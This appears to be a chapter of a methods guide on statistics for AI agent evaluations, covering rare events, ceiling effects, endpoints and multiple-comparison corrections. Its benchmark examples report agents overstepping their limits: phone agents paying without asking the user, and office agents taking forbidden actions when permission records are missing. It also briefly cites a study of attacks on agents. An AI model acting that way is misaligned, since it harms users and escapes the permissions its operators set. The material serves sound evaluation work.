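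Hong and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that "low event rates in both arms limit informativeness". They are less cautious in the abstract, where they write that the models "did not substantially increase" completion but were associated with a modest benefit. The first claim is fair for the difference in percentage points but not for the ratio, and the second depends on secondary and post-hoc results. A more accurate summary would be that the trial found no evidence of a benefit on its primary endpoint, could not exclude a doubling of the completion rate, and produced some evidence of faster progress that a new trial should test.

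### Safe agents and incapable agents

Safety evaluators hope for a rate of unsafe actions near zero, but an agent can achieve one without being safe. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents that operate smartphone apps. They collected 700 moments at which the next action could cause harm, such as a page that demands payment before a download. An agent could take the safe action, such as asking the user first, take the unsafe one and pay, or do nothing relevant, such as tapping elsewhere on the screen.

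The small model AutoGLM 9B took unsafe actions slightly less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro (9.5 against 10.4 per cent of cases), but it also took the safe action far less often (19 against 62 per cent). AutoGLM did nothing relevant in the remaining 71.5 per cent of cases.

An agent can easily look safe just because it is unable to act. When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots from 200 cases, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0 to 4.1 per cent, mainly because the agents took fewer relevant actions. The share of cases without a relevant action rose from 35 to 77 per cent, while the unsafe share of the remaining relevant actions barely changed, from about 20 to 18 per cent.

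Tang and colleagues therefore also report the share of relevant actions that were safe, which is 67 per cent for AutoGLM and 86 per cent for Gemini. The weakness of this measure is that each agent in effect chooses which cases count towards it. AutoGLM acted in fewer than 200 of the 684 cases in the main analysis, and these may have been the easier ones. On a harder subset of 102 cases it never took a relevant action, so the measure is undefined. Papers should report all three shares together.

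They also conclude that general skill with phones does not reliably predict safe choices, since the correlation between the two was only 0.24. With eight models, the 95 per cent interval for that correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.81, so a strong relationship is still possible.

A *ceiling effect* is the same problem at the other end of the scale. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether office agents refuse requests that company records do not permit. In a controlled part of the study, four of six models took a forbidden action in at most one of 84 runs. Their safety scores are too close to 100 per cent to rank the four models.

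The main benchmark pairs each forbidden request with a permitted one, which distinguishes some models with similar safety scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.1 per cent on safety and Gemini 4 scored 98.2 per cent. But Astra completed only 84 per cent of the permitted requests and Gemini completed 94 per cent, so Gemini handled both requests correctly in 93 per cent of pairs and Astra in 83 per cent.

### Remedies and the questions they answer

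Evaluators can do several things about an endpoint near zero, but most of them change what the study measures.

| Remedy | Question after the change |
|---|---|
| Pilot, then more runs | The original question |
| Easier task or lower threshold | Do the arms differ on a less demanding version? |
| Graded or staged endpoint | How far do the runs get? |
| Time to event | How soon do the runs succeed? |
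| Fallback endpoint named in advance | A second question, fixed before the results |

A pilot can expose the problem before the main study. Suppose Hong and colleagues had first tested 20 people without models. If the true rate had been the assumed 18.8 per cent, the chance of seeing at most one completion would have been only 9 per cent. At the rate they later observed, it would have been 62 per cent. A pilot of that size would probably have revealed the problem, but it would have taken 20 people eight weeks, whereas a pilot of 20 agent runs usually costs much less.

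Evaluators can also narrow the question by what they do after a pilot. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, studied how often agents collapse, Chen's term for behaviour that degenerates during an episode. One experiment was to include an agent from a different vendor, but that agent did not collapse in any of 120 pilot episodes. Chen dropped it under a pre-registered stopping rule, which halved the experiment. Chen reports this as a deviation from the planned design and says that validation on an independent model remains open.

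The decision saved runs that would probably have shown nothing. But if evaluators keep only agents that show a behaviour, they cannot use the remaining data to estimate how common it is among agents in general. The zero in the pilot is also a result, because the bound for zero events limits that agent's collapse rate to 2.5 per cent if the episodes are independent.

### Easier and harder versions of the task

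After the last session, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of its original value because participants had received too little material to reach it. They did not yet know who had been in which arm, so the change could not favour either one. Lowering a threshold usually produces more events but makes success less meaningful.

An evaluation needs a harder version when scores are near its ceiling. In one condition, Zhao and Lin removed the records that would have shown whether a request was permitted. On 27 matched tasks, agents took the restricted action in 10.3 per cent of runs without those records, compared with 3.5 per cent of runs in which the records showed that permission was missing, a difference of 6.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 13.0).

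The new condition produced enough events for a comparison, but it tests whether agents stop when they cannot verify permission, rather than whether they obey a clear record. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 restricted actions. Without them, the difference is 1.8 points and its interval includes zero. Zhao and Lin singled out these tasks after seeing the results, so the breakdown is exploratory. They have prepared a harder set of 14 tasks but have not yet run it.

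### Staged endpoints and time to success

A staged endpoint records how far each run gets, like the average number of steps in AISI's cyber range. It works best when the evaluator chooses the stage that the intervention should affect.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, studied long security tasks in which an agent must find a piece of information and use it many steps later. They first tested a message meant to help the agent use the information. Both runs got far enough to receive the message in only two of five pairs, and all four of those runs succeeded, so the comparison provided almost no information.

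Shao and colleagues then moved the message earlier and made finding the information the primary endpoint, with completion secondary. They used another pilot, with five sets of matched runs, to settle the design and sample size, then tested the design on 92 new sets without adding the pilot data. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent found the information in 83 of 87 runs with the helpful message and 57 of 87 with an uninformative one (p about 0.000003).

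For that model, the intermediate stage was an excellent substitute for completion, or what medical researchers call a *surrogate endpoint*, because 205 of the 210 runs that reached it also finished. With the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, only 90 of the 249 runs that reached the stage also finished. The endpoint had also left plenty of room for improvement with the earlier model, but the newer agent found the information in 90 of 91 runs with the uninformative message, so the helpful message could have added at most one run. Instead, it reduced the number to 72.

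Shao and colleagues also reported completion, so readers could see that the substitute no longer worked. An evaluator who uses a staged endpoint should check, for each new model, how often runs that reach the stage finish.

Time to event is less useful when few runs succeed. Hong and colleagues compared the average time without success, counting the whole trial for people who never succeeded. For the full core sequence, the average was about 52 days in both arms, with a difference of 0.1 days (interval −1.3 to 1.5). With only nine completions, nearly everyone had the same value. For cell culture, where more than half the participants succeeded, the average was six days shorter with models (p = 0.02). Timing helps most when nearly all runs succeed but some take much longer than others, although it then measures speed and not whether an agent can do the task at all.

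### A fallback endpoint named in advance

An evaluator can register a second endpoint and a rule for switching to it. As with Tarone's procedure, the rule must depend only on the total number of events across both arms. If the evaluator then runs only the selected test, using Fisher's test or a permutation test, the false-positive rate stays at or below 5 per cent. If the evaluator instead tests the primary endpoint first and tests the second only when the primary result is not significant, the rate can rise to nearly 10 per cent.

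The software company in the invented example could have worked out such a rule before its first run. With five runs per arm, Fisher's test can give a p-value below 0.05 only if four, five or six of the ten runs contain a database login. The company could have written that, with any other total, the primary endpoint would become the number of turns with a command outside the project folder. Only one run contained a login, so the rule would have applied. The company would then have had to report the p-value of 0.88 from shuffling whole runs as its main result, even if the notice looked better on some other measure.

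Such a rule should not rest on the smallest attainable p-value alone. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, five completions would have been enough for a significant result if all five had been in the model arm. With a threshold of five, the trial's nine completions would have been enough to keep the original endpoint, despite its low power. A larger study should base the threshold on the precision it needs, such as the 32 events that give an interval of about a factor of two on each side. With that threshold, nine completions would have triggered a switch to another endpoint, such as the number of registered milestones each person reached. The main result would then have been about progress through the tasks, and the question about completion would have remained open.

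## A coding-agent memory trial with 23 unplanned tests: correcting secondary comparisons

An analyst can use a trial's logs for many comparisons beyond the main one. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) made 23 unplanned comparisons in a trial of memory for coding agents and published all of them. An agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software around the agent shortens it. This step is called *compaction*, and it causes the agent to lose its earlier findings. In the memory arm, after every compaction, the software again showed the coding agent the latest finding from a helper agent that searches the code. The other arm had no reminder. Both arms used the same small model, Gemma 4 31B, on the same tasks.

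The author has a tie to a maker of memory software, also called Renor, and the paper cites the maker's unpublished usage data. The trial did not test that software, and the main result does not favour memory.

### Six tasks that decided the comparison

The agent solved 29 of the first 48 tasks with memory and 25 without it. Renor then added 50 tasks, on which the result reversed, with 18 solved with memory and 23 without. These are the results task by task:

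| Tasks | Both arms solved | Only memory solved | Only no-memory solved | Neither solved | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 48 (primary) | 24 | 5 | 1 | 18 | 0.22 |
| Extension, 50 | 17 | 1 | 6 | 26 | 0.125 |
| All 98 | 41 | 6 | 7 | 44 | 1 |

The p-values come from the exact *McNemar test*, which, as in Asjad's comparison of decompiled code, uses only the tasks on which the two arms differ. The arms differ on six of the first 48 tasks. If memory made no difference, these six results would be like coin tosses, with 64 equally likely outcomes. Seven outcomes have at least five heads and another seven have at least five tails, so the two-sided p-value is 14/64, or 0.22. An ordinary test of two proportions, which ignores the pairing, gives 0.41.

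Across all 98 tasks, the difference is −1.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of −8.3 to 6.3. The data therefore exclude a gain of more than about six points and a loss of more than about eight, but a small effect in either direction is still possible.

### An arm compared with itself

Renor also ran the no-memory arm twice on the first 48 tasks and compared the two sets of runs, a check known as an *A/A comparison*. The sets differed only by chance, but nine tasks (19 per cent) changed outcome. The agent solved six of these only in the second set and three only in the first, so its total rose from 25 to 28. Chance alone moved the score by three tasks, compared with the four-task gain in the memory arm.

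If Renor had used the second set as the baseline, memory would have been ahead by 29 to 28. On its second attempt, the agent without memory also solved all five tasks that only the memory arm had solved at first. The two arms had different outcomes on six tasks, fewer than the nine on which the no-memory arm's own two attempts differed.

An A/A comparison also helps with planning. If two equally good arms disagree on a share *d* of *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about √(*d*/*n*). With *d* = 0.19 and *n* = 48, the standard error is 6.3 points, and the minimum detectable effect at 80 per cent power is 2.8 times as large, or about 18 points. With all 98 tasks, the minimum detectable effect is about 12 points. Renor would have needed about 590 tasks to detect a five-point improvement with one run per task in each arm. Running each task several times and comparing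 the averages would reduce that number.

### A primary endpoint fixed five minutes before the results

Renor froze a registration before the trial and recorded later changes in a timestamped log. The paper describes its primary endpoint, the share of tasks solved in each arm's first run, as a documented deviation from that registration. According to the log, Renor fixed the endpoint's final form five minutes before saving the first results to the project's repository. Earlier, after reading logs from only the no-memory arm, Renor had changed the main subject from lessons carried between tasks to reminders within a task.

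A timestamp shows when results entered the repository, but somebody may have seen them sooner, so a margin of five minutes is weak protection against choosing the more favourable endpoint. This matters little here because Renor had registered an analysis that averages all available runs of each task, and it gives a similar gain of 5.2 points, with an interval of −3.1 to 12.5. If the two analyses had disagreed, readers would have needed to see both.

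Renor decided on the 50-task extension after seeing the first result, but registered it as a separate study with its own primary test. The extension's result is therefore independent of the first. The analysis of all 98 tasks reuses the data that prompted the extension, and Renor labels it secondary.

Renor did not register a test of whether the two sets of tasks differ. Memory won five of the six disagreements in the first set and one of seven in the second, for which Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.03. This is weak evidence that memory helps on one computing service and hurts on another, because the only reason to run the test is that the two results looked different. The extension also used a different mix of tasks as well as another service, so even a real difference would have several possible causes.

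### From 6 against 0 to 5 against 5

The lowest p-value among the 23 unplanned tests came from the 16 tasks that Renor ran on the computing service Modal. The model leaked internal reasoning text into its output in 6 of the 16 runs with memory and in none of the 16 runs without it. The one-sided p-value is 0.0088, and the two-sided p-value is 0.018.

Renor then wrote the hypothesis as fixed program code before reading any memory results from another service, Kaggle, and tested it on 32 tasks there. The leak occurred in five runs in each arm (p = 0.63). A second hypothesis from Modal, that memory leads to more compactions before the agent first submits its work, had a p-value of 0.059 on Modal and 0.16 on Kaggle.

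If the Kaggle arms are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in leaks is about −18 to 18 percentage points. This rules out a gap as large as the 38 points on Modal, but not a moderate one. Renor considers differences in the serving software the most likely explanation for the Modal result. Such differences could explain why leaks without memory were more common on Kaggle, but not the gap between the two Modal arms, which used the same software. That gap was therefore either due to chance or an effect that depends on something particular to Modal.

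Most of the other unplanned tests concern repeated actions, such as reading the same file twice. The number of repeats per compaction, the registered secondary endpoint, did not differ clearly between the arms (p = 0.27). On Kaggle alone it was lower with memory (p = 0.019), and on Modal it was higher, but not significantly. Two memory runs on Modal resubmitted the same finished patch 441 and 385 times, which accounts for the increase there.

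The endpoint, repeats per compaction, is also a ratio. The memory material adds about 2,000 tokens to every request, so the memory arm reached the length limit sooner and compacted more often, 45 times against 23 on Modal. The extra compactions alone can lower the ratio. Renor therefore tried raw repeats per task and repeats per tool call, with and without the extra submissions, for each service and for both together, so a reasonable check on one endpoint grew into a long list of tests.

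### The chance of a false positive in 23 tests

If none of the 23 comparisons reflected a real effect and they were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²³, or 69 per cent. On average, 1.15 of the p-values would fall below 0.05, and Renor found five.

Five is less surprising than it seems because the tests overlap. Three of the five are versions of the same measure on the same Kaggle runs. Overlap lowers the chance of getting at least one false positive, but when there is one, others are more likely to accompany it. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* simulated medical data with no real effect and analysed each data set in 48 overlapping ways. At least one analysis was significant in about 70 per cent of data sets with 100 patients, compared with the 91 per cent expected from 48 independent tests.

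That study recommends a correction that allows for the overlap. In an agent trial, the analyst would shuffle the arm labels many times, repeat all the tests after each shuffle and record the lowest p-value. Each test's adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles in which the lowest p-value is at or below the one originally observed for that test. In the simulations, this kept the chance of any false positive at 5 per cent, while the simpler Bonferroni correction was stricter than necessary.

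None of Renor's 23 results remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by 23 and so raises the lowest from 0.0088 to 0.20. Even this correction may be too lenient, because Renor found the leaks by studying the Modal logs, and nobody can count the patterns that a person considers and drops while reading logs.

### Four corrections on five p-values

Suppose the software company in the invented example repeats its study with more runs and registers five secondary comparisons in a fixed order. The table gives adjusted p-values for three methods, and a comparison passes if its adjusted value is 0.05 or lower. The fourth method, fixed-order testing, uses the original p-values.

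| Secondary comparison, in registered order | P-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands outside the folder | 0.021 | 0.105 | 0.063 | 0.035 | passes |
| Questions to the user | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | passes |
| Minutes taken | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | fails |
| Tests repaired | 0.012 | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.030 | not tested |
| Files changed | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.044 | not tested |

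The *Bonferroni* correction, which *Etymologia* (2015) credits to Olive Jean Dunn despite its name, relies on the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If five tests each use a threshold of 0.01, the chance of at least one false positive, called the *family-wise error rate*, is therefore at most 5 per cent, however much the tests overlap.

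*Holm's* method controls the same error rate as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer significant results. It sorts the p-values and multiplies the lowest by five, the next by four, and so on, stopping at the first product above 0.05. An adjusted value lower than the one before it is raised to match. If *k* of the five comparisons have no real effect, at least *k* comparisons remain when the method reaches the lowest p-value among those *k*, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*k*. The chance that any of the *k* p-values falls below 0.05/*k* is at most 5 per cent. Holm's method is therefore a better default than Bonferroni's, although Bonferroni's is easier to apply to confidence intervals.

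Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It also sorts the p-values, then finds the highest rank *i* at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × *i*/5. Here that rank is 4, where the p-value of 0.035 is below the threshold of 0.04, so the four lowest p-values pass. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Because the false discovery rate is a long-run average, controlling it suits an evaluator who screens dozens of behaviours and will retest the promising ones. For a single claim about a safeguard, the family-wise error rate is more relevant.

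*Fixed-order testing* compares each p-value with 0.05 in the registered order and stops at the first failure. It controls the family-wise error rate because a false positive can occur only if the first comparison without a real effect passes, which has a 5 per cent chance. But a poor choice early in the list ends the testing. The company can't claim that more tests were repaired, despite a p-value of 0.012, because it had put minutes taken first and that comparison failed. Fixed-order testing is useful when runs are few, since its threshold stays at 0.05 however many comparisons are listed.

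None of Renor's results is statistically significant under any of these methods except fixed-order testing, which cannot be used here because nobody ordered the comparisons in advance. The lowest adjusted p-value under Benjamini and Hochberg's method is 0.18.

### What three agent studies corrected

The result of any correction depends on which comparisons the analyst puts in the *family*, the set of tests corrected together. In *PresenceBench*, Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models give better answers when given a description of the user's current state, such as their capacity for complex material. The researchers all work for or hold shares in the company that developed the description and its accompanying response policy.

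Human raters looked for safety failures, such as softening an instruction to seek emergency care, and found 6 in 72 cases with the policy and 1 in 72 without any description of the user. The interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.116, which Holm's method raises to 0.579. The ratio implies a family of five comparisons.

The correction has little effect on the conclusion, because the uncorrected p-value of 0.116 was already not significant. But the corrected value of 0.579 looks far more reassuring than the interval, which extends to almost 16 extra failures per 100 cases. Correcting a test for harm makes a real harm easier to miss, and here a missed harm would benefit the company. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues describe the imbalance as a hypothesis for further study and publish the counts and the interval, which are more useful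 than either p-value.

They did not correct their favourable results for multiple comparisons. Raters compared answers that four models gave with and without a description of the user. Three of the eight 95 per cent intervals for raters' preferences excluded an even split, all in favour of the description. If the intervals were independent and the description had no effect, three or more would exclude an even split in less than 1 per cent of studies. The true figure is higher because the comparisons share answers and scenarios. The paper states that it is exploratory and presents multiple comparisons without a confirmatory correction, so readers can allow for this.

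By contrast, Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, corrected seven primary comparisons together with Holm's method and used the Benjamini-Hochberg method for secondary comparisons within single models. The study tested whether changes to a tool's interface help agents continue safely after a failure, such as when a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. Wang fixed the analysis plan before looking at the combined results but did not register it publicly. All seven primary comparisons have an adjusted p-value of 0.0007. The test used 10,000 random rearrangements, so its lowest possible p-value is about 0.0001, which Holm's method multiplies by seven.

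The correction for seven tests is sound, but the choice of unit matters more. Most comparisons have 72 pairs, and Wang notes that an analysis of differences between models rests on only eight groups of pairs, one per task. Six of the seven primary tests are two-sided, and the seventh is a one-sided test of whether agents still find the right tools. If the primary tests also rest on eight tasks each, tests that keep each task's pairs together can't give p-values below 2/2⁸, or 0.008, when two-sided and 1/2⁸, or 0.004, when one-sided. Holm's method would raise these to 0.047 and 0.027 at best, so all seven could still pass, but the six two-sided tests only narrowly. This hardly weakens the two largest results, in which the agent recovered from the failure in every pair with the feature and in none without it, but it matters more for the smaller effects.

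In the third study, *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) renamed tools on three security benchmarks to see whether this changed how often attacks on agents succeeded. They corrected five comparisons per model with Holm's method on one benchmark and reported intervals without correction on the other two. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an explicitly threatening tool name lowered the attack success rate by 3.9 points compared with a neutral name of similar form. The interval (−7.2 to −0.8) excludes zero, but the p-value rises from 0.014 to 0.068 after correction.

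A reader who saw only the interval would count this as an effect. Karamchandani and colleagues state that their corrections do not apply to the displayed intervals. A Bonferroni-adjusted interval for five comparisons would run from about −8.1 to 0.3. The p-value also depends on the choice of family, and would rise from 0.068 to about 0.12 if both models' ten tests were put into one family.

An evaluator can define the family of comparisons in the registration to avoid choosing it after seeing the results. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) used Holm's method within registered groups of comparisons and labelled all other analyses secondary.

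### Whether to correct at all

Some researchers reject routine correction. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, points out that a test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, whether a study contains one test or a billion. Correction lowers that chance but makes the study miss more real effects. Rothman also argues that the premise of correction, that chance is the first explanation for whatever we observe, undermines empirical research, which assumes that nature follows regular laws.

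Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, adds that the meaning of a result should not depend on how many other tests a researcher ran. For Renor's leak result, the same 32 runs give a corrected p-value of 0.20 with 23 unplanned tests but would have given 0.044 with five. Perneger also argues that Bonferroni's method addresses the hypothesis that no effect exists anywhere, which rarely interests anyone. Perneger thinks it is usually better to describe which tests the researchers ran and why.

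Frane replies that Bonferroni's method limits false positives even when some of the effects are real. A researcher can therefore make a claim about each comparison separately, rather than only reject the general hypothesis that none of the effects is real.

Whether the other objections hold depends on how the results are reported. Rothman is right about any one test that a researcher chose beforehand and would have reported whatever its result. But if a report presents the lowest of 23 p-values as its finding, the relevant chance is the 69 per cent chance that at least one of them falls below 0.05. An agent's logs make such selection easy, because each new comparison takes only a few lines of code. Perneger's advice works only if the description is complete, as Renor's is, because readers need the full list of tests to apply whatever correction they like.

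Bender and Lange (2001), in *Adjusting for multiple testing*, consider corrections underused in medical research. But according to a summary in *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy*, they recommend correction only for well-targeted hypotheses, because exploratory tests often lack the structure it needs. Savitz and Olshan (1998), in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, defend reporting descriptive results without correction and agree with one of their critics that researchers should seldom use hypothesis tests.

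In *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) instead recommend a multilevel model, which pulls uncertain estimates towards their common average, as described earlier for AISI's cyber ranges. This makes extreme results less likely to mislead.

On Renor's three computing services, for example, memory changed the share of solved tasks by 6 points (Modal), 9 points (Kaggle) and −10 points (AWS). If the true effects vary between services with a standard deviation of 5 points, a multilevel model would shrink these estimates to about 2, 5 and −5. The 5-point standard deviation is an assumption, and three services are too few to estimate it. The method also needs comparisons of the same kind. There is no obvious way to average a change in leaked text with a change in compactions, so the method is a poor fit for most of Renor's 23 tests.

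Medical regulators and journals have turned parts of this debate into rules. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), covers how companies should group and order endpoints and control false positives. The concern arises mainly in trials meant to support a drug's approval or label claims, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Addresses Issues with the Use of Multiple Endpoints in Final Guidance*. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) welcomed the guidance in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, calling practice in this area "quite confused (and confusing!)".

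The FDA's reasoning also applies to a developer who wants to claim that a safeguard works. If success on any one of five endpoints would allow that claim, the developer has five chances to make it falsely and should correct for all five. Choosing one primary endpoint is easier. MPOG (2025), an anaesthesia research network, suggests doing that, or using one overall measure, before resorting to corrections.

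The 2019 statistical guidelines of the *New England Journal of Medicine* instead ask authors who did not plan a correction to report secondary results as estimates with 95 per cent intervals and no p-values, and to state that the intervals are unadjusted. This shifts attention from significance to the size of an effect, but the problem of multiple comparisons remains because readers can still check whether an interval excludes zero. With 23 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance that at least one interval excludes zero is again 69 per cent. It is therefore essential to state that the intervals are unadjusted.

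### Reporting a comparison without correction

Next to an uncorrected comparison, a report should state that the interval is unadjusted and give the number of comparisons, including how the authors counted them. Renor's 23, for example, exclude the registered tests, the replications, the A/A comparison and a second count of the compaction hypothesis on the same logs. The report should also state there which comparisons the authors planned, and whether they planned them before seeing any results.

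For the leaked text on Modal, such a report might read: "The model leaked reasoning text in 6 of 16 runs with memory and none of 16 without it, a difference of 38 percentage points (unadjusted 95 per cent interval 10 to 61). We noticed this in the logs, and it is one of 23 unplanned comparisons, all listed in the appendix. On 32 other tasks, the leak occurred in five runs in each arm."

The unadjusted interval is well above zero, but a Bonferroni adjustment for 23 comparisons would widen it to about −7 to 72 points. The last sentence of the example is more valuable than either interval, because a replication tests the hypothesis on new data, whereas correction only applies a stricter standard to the data that suggested it. When new runs are easy to collect, an evaluator should pick the one or two most interesting secondary results, specify the test in code in advance, as Renor did, and run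 it on new data.

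## Six seeds and a claimed mechanism: what a weak primary result can support

Evaluators usually want to explain a difference between arms, even when the difference is uncertain. In *Coverage, Not Credit*, Ge (2026) proposed a cause for a performance loss and tested it by removing the cause. The loss was not statistically significant in one of the two benchmarks.

Ge trained small agents that work in four stages: they write a plan, select a tool, fill in the tool's arguments and compose the final answer. Training adjusts a few numbers attached to each stage and leaves the language model fixed. Each round tests only four to eight pairs of random changes to these numbers. A pair consists of a change and its opposite, and the training program moves the numbers towards the one that scores better. Ge asked whether it is better to use the pairs on the stage that has caused the most failures or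 to divide them evenly among the stages.

Each arm had one training run per seed, and runs with the same seed shared their random choices, so Ge could compare the arms in matched pairs. In the main experiment, with eight seeds, concentrating on the stage blamed for most failures did not raise the average success rate during training, which was 0.003 lower than with even sharing on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.77). Concentrating on a randomly chosen stage in each round lowered the rate by 0.074 (p = 0.008).

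### Removing the suspected cause

Ge suspected that the harm came from rounds in which the stage that most needed improvement received no pairs. Across six ways of dividing the pairs, the loss grew roughly in proportion to the share of such rounds. That pattern could have other causes, so Ge tested a "coverage floor", which guarantees every stage at least one pair per round. If the rounds without pairs for the neediest stage cause the harm, the floor should remove it.

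The first benchmark had 32 simple tool-use tasks. The routing rule gave all six pairs to one stage, and it picked that stage at random in half of the rounds on average. The second had 48 tasks adapted from a public function-calling benchmark, and the rule always chose the stage blamed for most failures. Both experiments had six seeds. The table gives differences in average success rate.

| Comparison | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
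|---|---|---|
| Concentrated, no floor, minus even sharing | −0.0273 (p = 0.062) | −0.107 (p = 0.031) |
| Concentrated, with floor, minus even sharing | −0.0056 (equivalence test passed) | +0.026 (p = 0.219) |
| Improvement from the floor | +0.0217 (no direct test reported) | +0.133 (p = 0.031) |

### Two neighbouring p-values

Ge used an exact sign-flip test, which works like the signed-rank test on Asjad's five pairs but uses the average difference instead of ranks. With six pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, when all the differences have the same sign. The next lowest is 4/64, or 0.0625, when only the smallest difference has the opposite sign. The p-values of 0.031 and 0.062 in the table are therefore the two lowest values the test can give. In the first benchmark, the routing rule did worse in five of six seeds, and the one small exception was enough to make the result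 "not significant".

The same step in p-value separates two versions of another result. Ge later tested the trained agents on 96 unseen functions. In the final round, a gentler routing rule, which shares out the pairs according to blame, beat sharing them evenly by 0.047 (p = 0.031). Averaged over the last three rounds, the advantage was nearly the same, at 0.040 (p = 0.062).

The sign-flip test also gives a p-value of 0.031 for effects of very different strength. The 95 per cent interval for the floor's improvement on the second benchmark is 0.121 to 0.145, so the estimate is about 28 standard errors from zero. If the differences are normally distributed, a *t*-test gives a p-value of about one in a million. With six seeds, the interval is much more informative than the sign-flip p-value.

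An earlier experiment also gives better evidence of harm in the first benchmark than the p-value of 0.062. With eight seeds and four pairs per round, the same routing rule lowered the success rate by 0.033 (95 per cent interval 0.005 to 0.061, p = 0.023). The two experiments share six seeds, so they are not fully independent, but together they make some harm likely.

### Significant in one arm and not in the other

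On the second benchmark, the harm was significant without the floor and not significant with it. The floor may work, but these two results don't show that it does, because neither test compares the two arms with each other.

Gelman (2005) described this error as common in applied research, and a 2006 article by Gelman and Hal Stern made the point widely known. Two results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold without differing significantly, even when their p-values are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 from two identical experiments. The estimates are 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, a gap of 1.53. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each estimate, so the difference is only 1.53/√2, or 1.08, of its own standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.28.

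Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, searched 513 articles from five leading journals for this error. In 157 of them, the researchers compared two effects in a way that could lead to it. They used the correct test in 78 of these articles and made the error at least once in the other 79. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the correct test would have been significant anyway in about a third of the 79, but could not tell for the rest. Some of the errors concerned minor points, so 79 is not a count of false conclusions.

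One of Ge's own comparisons needs the same caution. Concentrating on the blamed stage made little difference for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (−0.003, p = 0.77) but was significantly worse for one with 3 billion (−0.027, p = 0.031). Ge writes that the first result "does not transfer" to the larger model. The two estimates differ by 0.024, and a direct test of that difference would give a p-value of about 0.08 if the second estimate were as precise as the first. Ge's broader point, that concentrating on the blamed stage is harmful in some settings, has stronger support from a model of another family, where the loss was 0.095, and from the second benchmark, where it was 0.118.

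### The direct test and its cost

The correct test estimates the difference between the two differences, which statisticians call an *interaction*. Suppose the software company in the invented example wants to know whether its notice works better for one model than for another. It has four groups of runs (each model with and without the notice) and calculates

(notice − plain for model A) − (notice − plain for model B).

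If *N* runs are divided equally among the four groups and the standard deviation between runs is σ, the notice's average effect across both models is the difference between the averages of two halves of the runs. Its standard error is 2σ/√*N*. The interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the runs, and its standard error is 4σ/√*N*. Halving a standard error takes four times as many runs. Detecting an average effect of half a standard deviation with 80 per cent power takes about 126 runs in total, and detecting an interaction of the same size takes about 502. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, detecting it with the same power takes 16 times as many runs.

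Ge's test of the floor is cheaper than this. Ge calls the improvement of 0.133 a "difference-in-differences", but both routing arms have the same comparison arm. Even sharing therefore cancels out:

(floor − even) − (no floor − even) = floor − no floor.

The remaining comparison is an ordinary paired one between two arms, without the fourfold penalty. On the second benchmark, it clearly favours the floor.

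Ge does not report this test for the first benchmark. A rough paired *t*-test of the 0.0217 improvement, based on the published averages and standard deviations, would give a p-value of about 0.19 if the two differences were uncorrelated across seeds and about 0.05 if they were perfectly correlated. The sign-flip test could still give 0.031 if the floor helped in all six seeds. Readers can check this using the results for each seed in Ge's supplementary data.

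### What the equivalence test adds

For the first benchmark, Ge relies on an *equivalence test*. Its null hypothesis is that the difference is large enough to matter, so rejecting it is evidence that the difference is smaller than that. In an ordinary test, the null hypothesis is that there is no difference.

The evaluator first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Ge chose 0.02 in either direction, which is about a third of a task in each round's batch of 16. The usual method, *two one-sided tests* (TOST), then separately tests whether the data rule out a true difference of −0.02 or lower and one of +0.02 or higher. With the floor, the average difference from even sharing was −0.0056, with a standard error of about 0.0051. That difference is 2.8 standard errors above the lower limit (p = 0.018) and 5.1 below the upper one (p = 0.002). Both p-values are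 below 0.05, so the arm passes.

The two tests give the same result as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval, here −0.016 to 0.005, lies entirely inside the margin. The level is 90 per cent because each test is one-sided and allows a 5 per cent error.

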